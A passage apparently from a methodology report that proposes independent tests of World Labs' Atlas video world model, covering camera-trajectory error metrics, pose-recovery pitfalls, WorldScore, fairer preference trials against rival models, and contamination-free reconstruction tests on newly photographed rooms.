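The hosted model could also change during a test. Testers can check for this by generating the same small set of videos at the start and end. If the two sets differ more than repeated runs on the same day do, something has probably changed.

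### Measuring the camera path without raters

To measure camera control directly, a tester chooses an image and a list of target camera poses, generates the video, and uses software to estimate the camera's actual poses from the frames. *World in World* (2026), a paper on re-rendering recorded videos along new camera paths, recovers the poses with the programs Depth Anything 3 and ViPE.

The recovered path has its own coordinate system and usually its own unit of length, so the tester must align it with the target. A simple way is to express all poses relative to the first frame, which is the input image. Let Rᵢ and cᵢ be the target orientation and position in frame i, and R̂ᵢ and ĉᵢ the recovered ones. The scale that brings the two paths closest together is

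s = Σᵢ (cᵢ · ĉᵢ) / Σᵢ ‖ĉᵢ‖²

The rotation error is the angle between the two orientations,

θᵢ = arccos((tr(Rᵢᵀ R̂ᵢ) − 1) / 2)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The translation error is the distance that remains between the two positions after scaling,

eᵢ = ‖s · ĉᵢ − cᵢ‖

The root mean square of eᵢ over all frames is called the absolute trajectory error.

Suppose the camera should move 2 metres to the right while panning 10 degrees, and the tester checks three frames. The table lists each position as the distance to the right, then the distance forward.

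| Frame | Target position (m) | Recovered position (own units) | After scaling (m) | Translation error (m) | Target pan | Recovered pan | Rotation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.99, 0 | 0.01 | 5° | 5.5° | 0.5° |
| End | 2, 0 | 1, 0.1 | 1.98, 0.20 | 0.20 | 10° | 12° | 2° |

Here s is 2.5 / 1.26, or about 1.98. The absolute trajectory error is 11.5 centimetres and the mean rotation error is 0.83 degrees. By the end, the camera has drifted 20 centimetres forward and turned 2 degrees too far. A rater might not notice either error. But in a frame 2,560 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the extra 2 degrees shift an object at the centre by about 77 pixels, so this video would clearly fail a test of "pixel-perfect" control.

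*WorldCast* (2026), a paper on generating videos of characters from widely different angles, reports relative translation and rotation errors as well as the absolute trajectory error. Relative errors measure mistakes in the camera's movement from one frame to another, rather than in its overall position. If a camera turns 5 degrees too far in the first second and then moves perfectly, its orientation stays wrong for the rest of the video, but its relative error is large only at the beginning.

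Scaling hides errors in the overall distance the camera moves. If the camera moves 1 metre instead of 2 but otherwise follows the path perfectly, the error after scaling is zero. To catch this, the tester needs to set the scale using an object of known size in the scene, such as a door.

### How pose recovery can go wrong

Pose-recovery software assumes all the frames show the same solid scene, and generated video can break that assumption. If a wall bends as the camera passes it, no camera path fits every frame. The software may then fail to return a path, or return a compromise that fits none of the frames well. Some newer programs have learned what typical rooms look like and may return a smooth, plausible path even from a badly distorted video.

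Moving objects also cause errors. If a crowd walks left across most of the picture, the software may estimate that the camera moved right. Blank walls, blur and repeated patterns such as identical windows give it few reliable points to match. Zooming in can look like moving the camera forward. When a camera only turns on the spot, nothing in the picture reveals distance, so the recovered positions are mostly noise and the tester should score only the rotation.

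Leaving out failures can distort the comparison. If the software fails on 5% of Atlas's videos and 30% of a rival's, the rival's average covers only its better videos. Testers should publish each model's failure rate and show how the ranking changes if every failure counts as a large error.

Two checks would make the results more trustworthy. The tester can run two recovery programs, as *World in World* did, and flag videos on which they disagree. The tester can also run the recovery programs on video with an exactly known camera path, such as a Marble scene rendered in ordinary graphics software. If a program is off by half a degree there, a gap of 0.2 degrees between two models means little.

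Testers can avoid recovering camera poses by using a path that ends where it began. *ENGRAM* (2026), a paper on memory in video world models, sends the camera along a closed path of 153 poses and compares the last frame with the initial image. A model that never moved the camera would also pass, so the tester must check that the camera left the starting point.

Testers should include videos of up to a minute, which World Labs' September test did not cover. *VivaWorld* (2026) tested six camera-controlled methods on up to 1,000 frames per scene and found that they did far worse on long videos than on short ones.

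### WorldScore

WorldScore, a public benchmark, includes a camera test that doesn't use raters. Fei-Fei Li published the benchmark with Haoyi Duan, Hong-Xing Yu, Sirui Chen and Jiajun Wu in April 2025. Anyone who reports Atlas's WorldScore results should mention her role, but it is not a serious objection, because anyone can inspect the benchmark and it came out 17 months before Atlas.

The benchmark has ten measures. Three cover control: whether the camera follows its path, whether the requested objects appear, and whether the scene matches the text. Four cover quality: 3D consistency, stable textures, consistent style and general appearance. The other three cover the accuracy, amount and smoothness of motion. *ENGRAM* explains that the Static score averages the first seven and the Dynamic score averages all ten.

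The difference matters for a model like Atlas that handles only some motion. WonderWorld generates only static scenes, and in the original 2025 results it scored 72.7 on Static but 50.9 on Dynamic because it received zeros for all three motion measures. *ENGRAM* leaves these entries blank instead. For Atlas, the Static score and the separate camera score would be most useful.

WorldScore builds its camera paths from simple moves such as "move left" and "pan left". *OctWorld* (2026), a paper on generating long, consistent videos, uses the benchmark's code with a fixed camera speed and amount of rotation. Its long-range test uses 200 selected photorealistic static scenes whose paths change direction at least three times. A tester could group all of WorldScore's static scenes by how many times their paths change direction and see whether Atlas's lead grows with that number, as World Labs claims.

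Like World Labs' own test, WorldScore gives camera instructions as text to general video models and as numbers to camera-controlled ones, so the inputs are unequal. In the 2025 results, WonderWorld scored 93 out of 100 for camera control and the text-driven CogVideoX scored 38. Atlas would probably beat most text-driven models easily, so comparing it with current models that accept camera poses would be more informative.

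The tester should also publish the rotation and translation errors separately, because WorldScore combines them by taking the square root of their product. A video with errors of 1 and 1 gets the same combined error as one with errors of 0.25 and 4. A camera that hardly turns but drifts well off its path can therefore score better than it should.

### A fairer preference test

Software can measure the path, but people are still better judges of whether a shot looks right. To improve on World Labs' test with human raters, a tester should give each rival the path in the most precise form it accepts.

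*PROWBench* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully video models render a scene specified by a program, shows that this is practical. It gave four models, EchoWM, SANA-WM, LingBot-World 2.0 and AlayaWorld v1.1, a first frame, a text prompt and the exact camera path. It gave MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5, two of Atlas's rivals in September, a text prompt and a reference video in which coloured boxes represented the objects. World Labs gave these two only an image and text.

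Rivals that depend on text for camera control should at least receive distances and angles. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tests models that lack pose input by giving them camera instructions that state how far to move or turn. An example would be "move 50 centimetres left, then turn 20 degrees right".

| Model | Suitable input |
| --- | --- |
| Atlas, LingBot-World 2.0, SANA-WM | Image and camera poses |
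| MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.5 | Image, text and a rough video that follows the exact path |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | Image and text with distances and angles |

LingBot-World 2.0, which takes camera input natively, would be a good rival to test against Atlas because its developers have released a checkpoint that testers can run. Plenty of other models accept camera control, and *WorldCrafter* (2026), a paper on memory in world models, compares its own model with eight recent ones.

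*WorldCrafter* also offers a reasonable design for the trials. It pairs each of 145 images, 83 of dynamic scenes and 62 of static ones, with five camera paths, which gives 725 videos per model. Its videos run from 528 to 1,648 frames, or about 22 to 69 seconds at 24 frames per second. H3 stops at 15 seconds, so it can't make videos that long. With ten-second clips, a rater could watch all 725 pairs for one rival side by side in about two hours.

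Raters should see an animation of the intended path through a plain room, so that they judge every video against the same target. They should answer one question about the camera and another about whether the scene stayed intact. *Beyond Visual Quality* also scores these separately. Running pose recovery on the same videos would show whether raters prefer videos with more accurate camera movement or just ones that look nicer.

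### Reconstruction of newly photographed places

World Labs hasn't disclosed when it collected Atlas's training data, so the safest approach is to photograph places after the version being tested is released, and to run the test before putting any of the pictures online. The place must also be new to Atlas, such as a storeroom that the tester rearranged that morning.

The tester would measure each room with a laser scanner, take about 25 photographs, and align them with the scan to get accurate camera poses. Atlas, Pi3X and the retrained VGGT-Ω would then reconstruct the room from different numbers of photographs, first without the camera poses and then with them if the model accepts them.

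The ratio between the models' errors would be more informative than the errors themselves, since the new rooms may be easier or harder than the old datasets. On ETH3D, Atlas's error was about half of Pi3X's. If the ratio were similar in 30 new rooms, contamination would be very unlikely to explain Atlas's lead. If the two models had similar errors there, contamination would become a more likely explanation, although ETH3D also includes outdoor areas, where Atlas may have a real advantage.

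Each set of photographs can be used for only one clean test, because World Labs may train its models on what customers upload. Paying customers should opt out before the first upload. The tester could also save the photographs of half the rooms to test the next version of Atlas.

People without a laser scanner could do a simpler version with a tape measure. They would set the scale of the splat scene from one known length, such as a door 2 metres high, then compare other lengths in the scene with the real ones. If a table is 1.60 metres long in reality and 1.55 in the scene, the error is about 3%. Testing thirty rooms would cost about $150, since a full splat scene takes 5,000 credits and World Labs charges a dollar per 1,000.

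The tester could also hold back a few of the photographs to check how well Atlas generates new views, which World Labs' September benchmarks did not measure.

### Why exported splats and videos are not point maps

Outsiders may not be able to repeat World Labs' 3D reconstruction test exactly with the web tools. In September, Atlas predicted one 3D point for each pixel of the input photographs. World Labs says Viewfinder also generates depth with each new frame, but the only export formats 爱范儿 lists are MP4 for video and PLY or SPZ for splats.

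An MP4 file contains only colour, so the tester would need another model to estimate distances. The score would reflect that model's errors as well as Atlas's.

Splats do contain 3D positions, but they don't record which blob belongs to which pixel. The tester has to place a virtual camera at the position of the original photograph and calculate a depth for each pixel, usually as a weighted average of the blobs along the line of sight,

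d = Σₖ wₖ dₖ / Σₖ wₖ

where dₖ is the distance to blob k and wₖ is how much it contributes to the pixel's colour. At the edge of a chair 2 metres away, with a wall 4 metres away behind it, a pixel may get half its colour from each. The formula gives 3 metres, where there is nothing at all. Atlas could have predicted both distances correctly and would still receive a large error.

A splat scene also combines many views, including some that Atlas invented. Combining them can fill a gap or correct a mistake in one photograph's depth map, or it can place an invented surface in front of a real one. The score could therefore be better or worse than in September even if the model hasn't changed.

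The input may differ too. If a web tool estimates camera poses from the photographs instead of using the ones supplied with each dataset, errors in those estimates will also affect the result.

The developer interface, which World Labs advertises for adding Atlas's capabilities to other applications, may avoid these problems. If it accepts camera poses and returns depth maps, a tester can calculate the points directly and score them as World Labs presumably did. Otherwise, the fairest option is to convert the output of Pi3X and VGGT-Ω into splats with the same software, then score all three models on the finished scenes.
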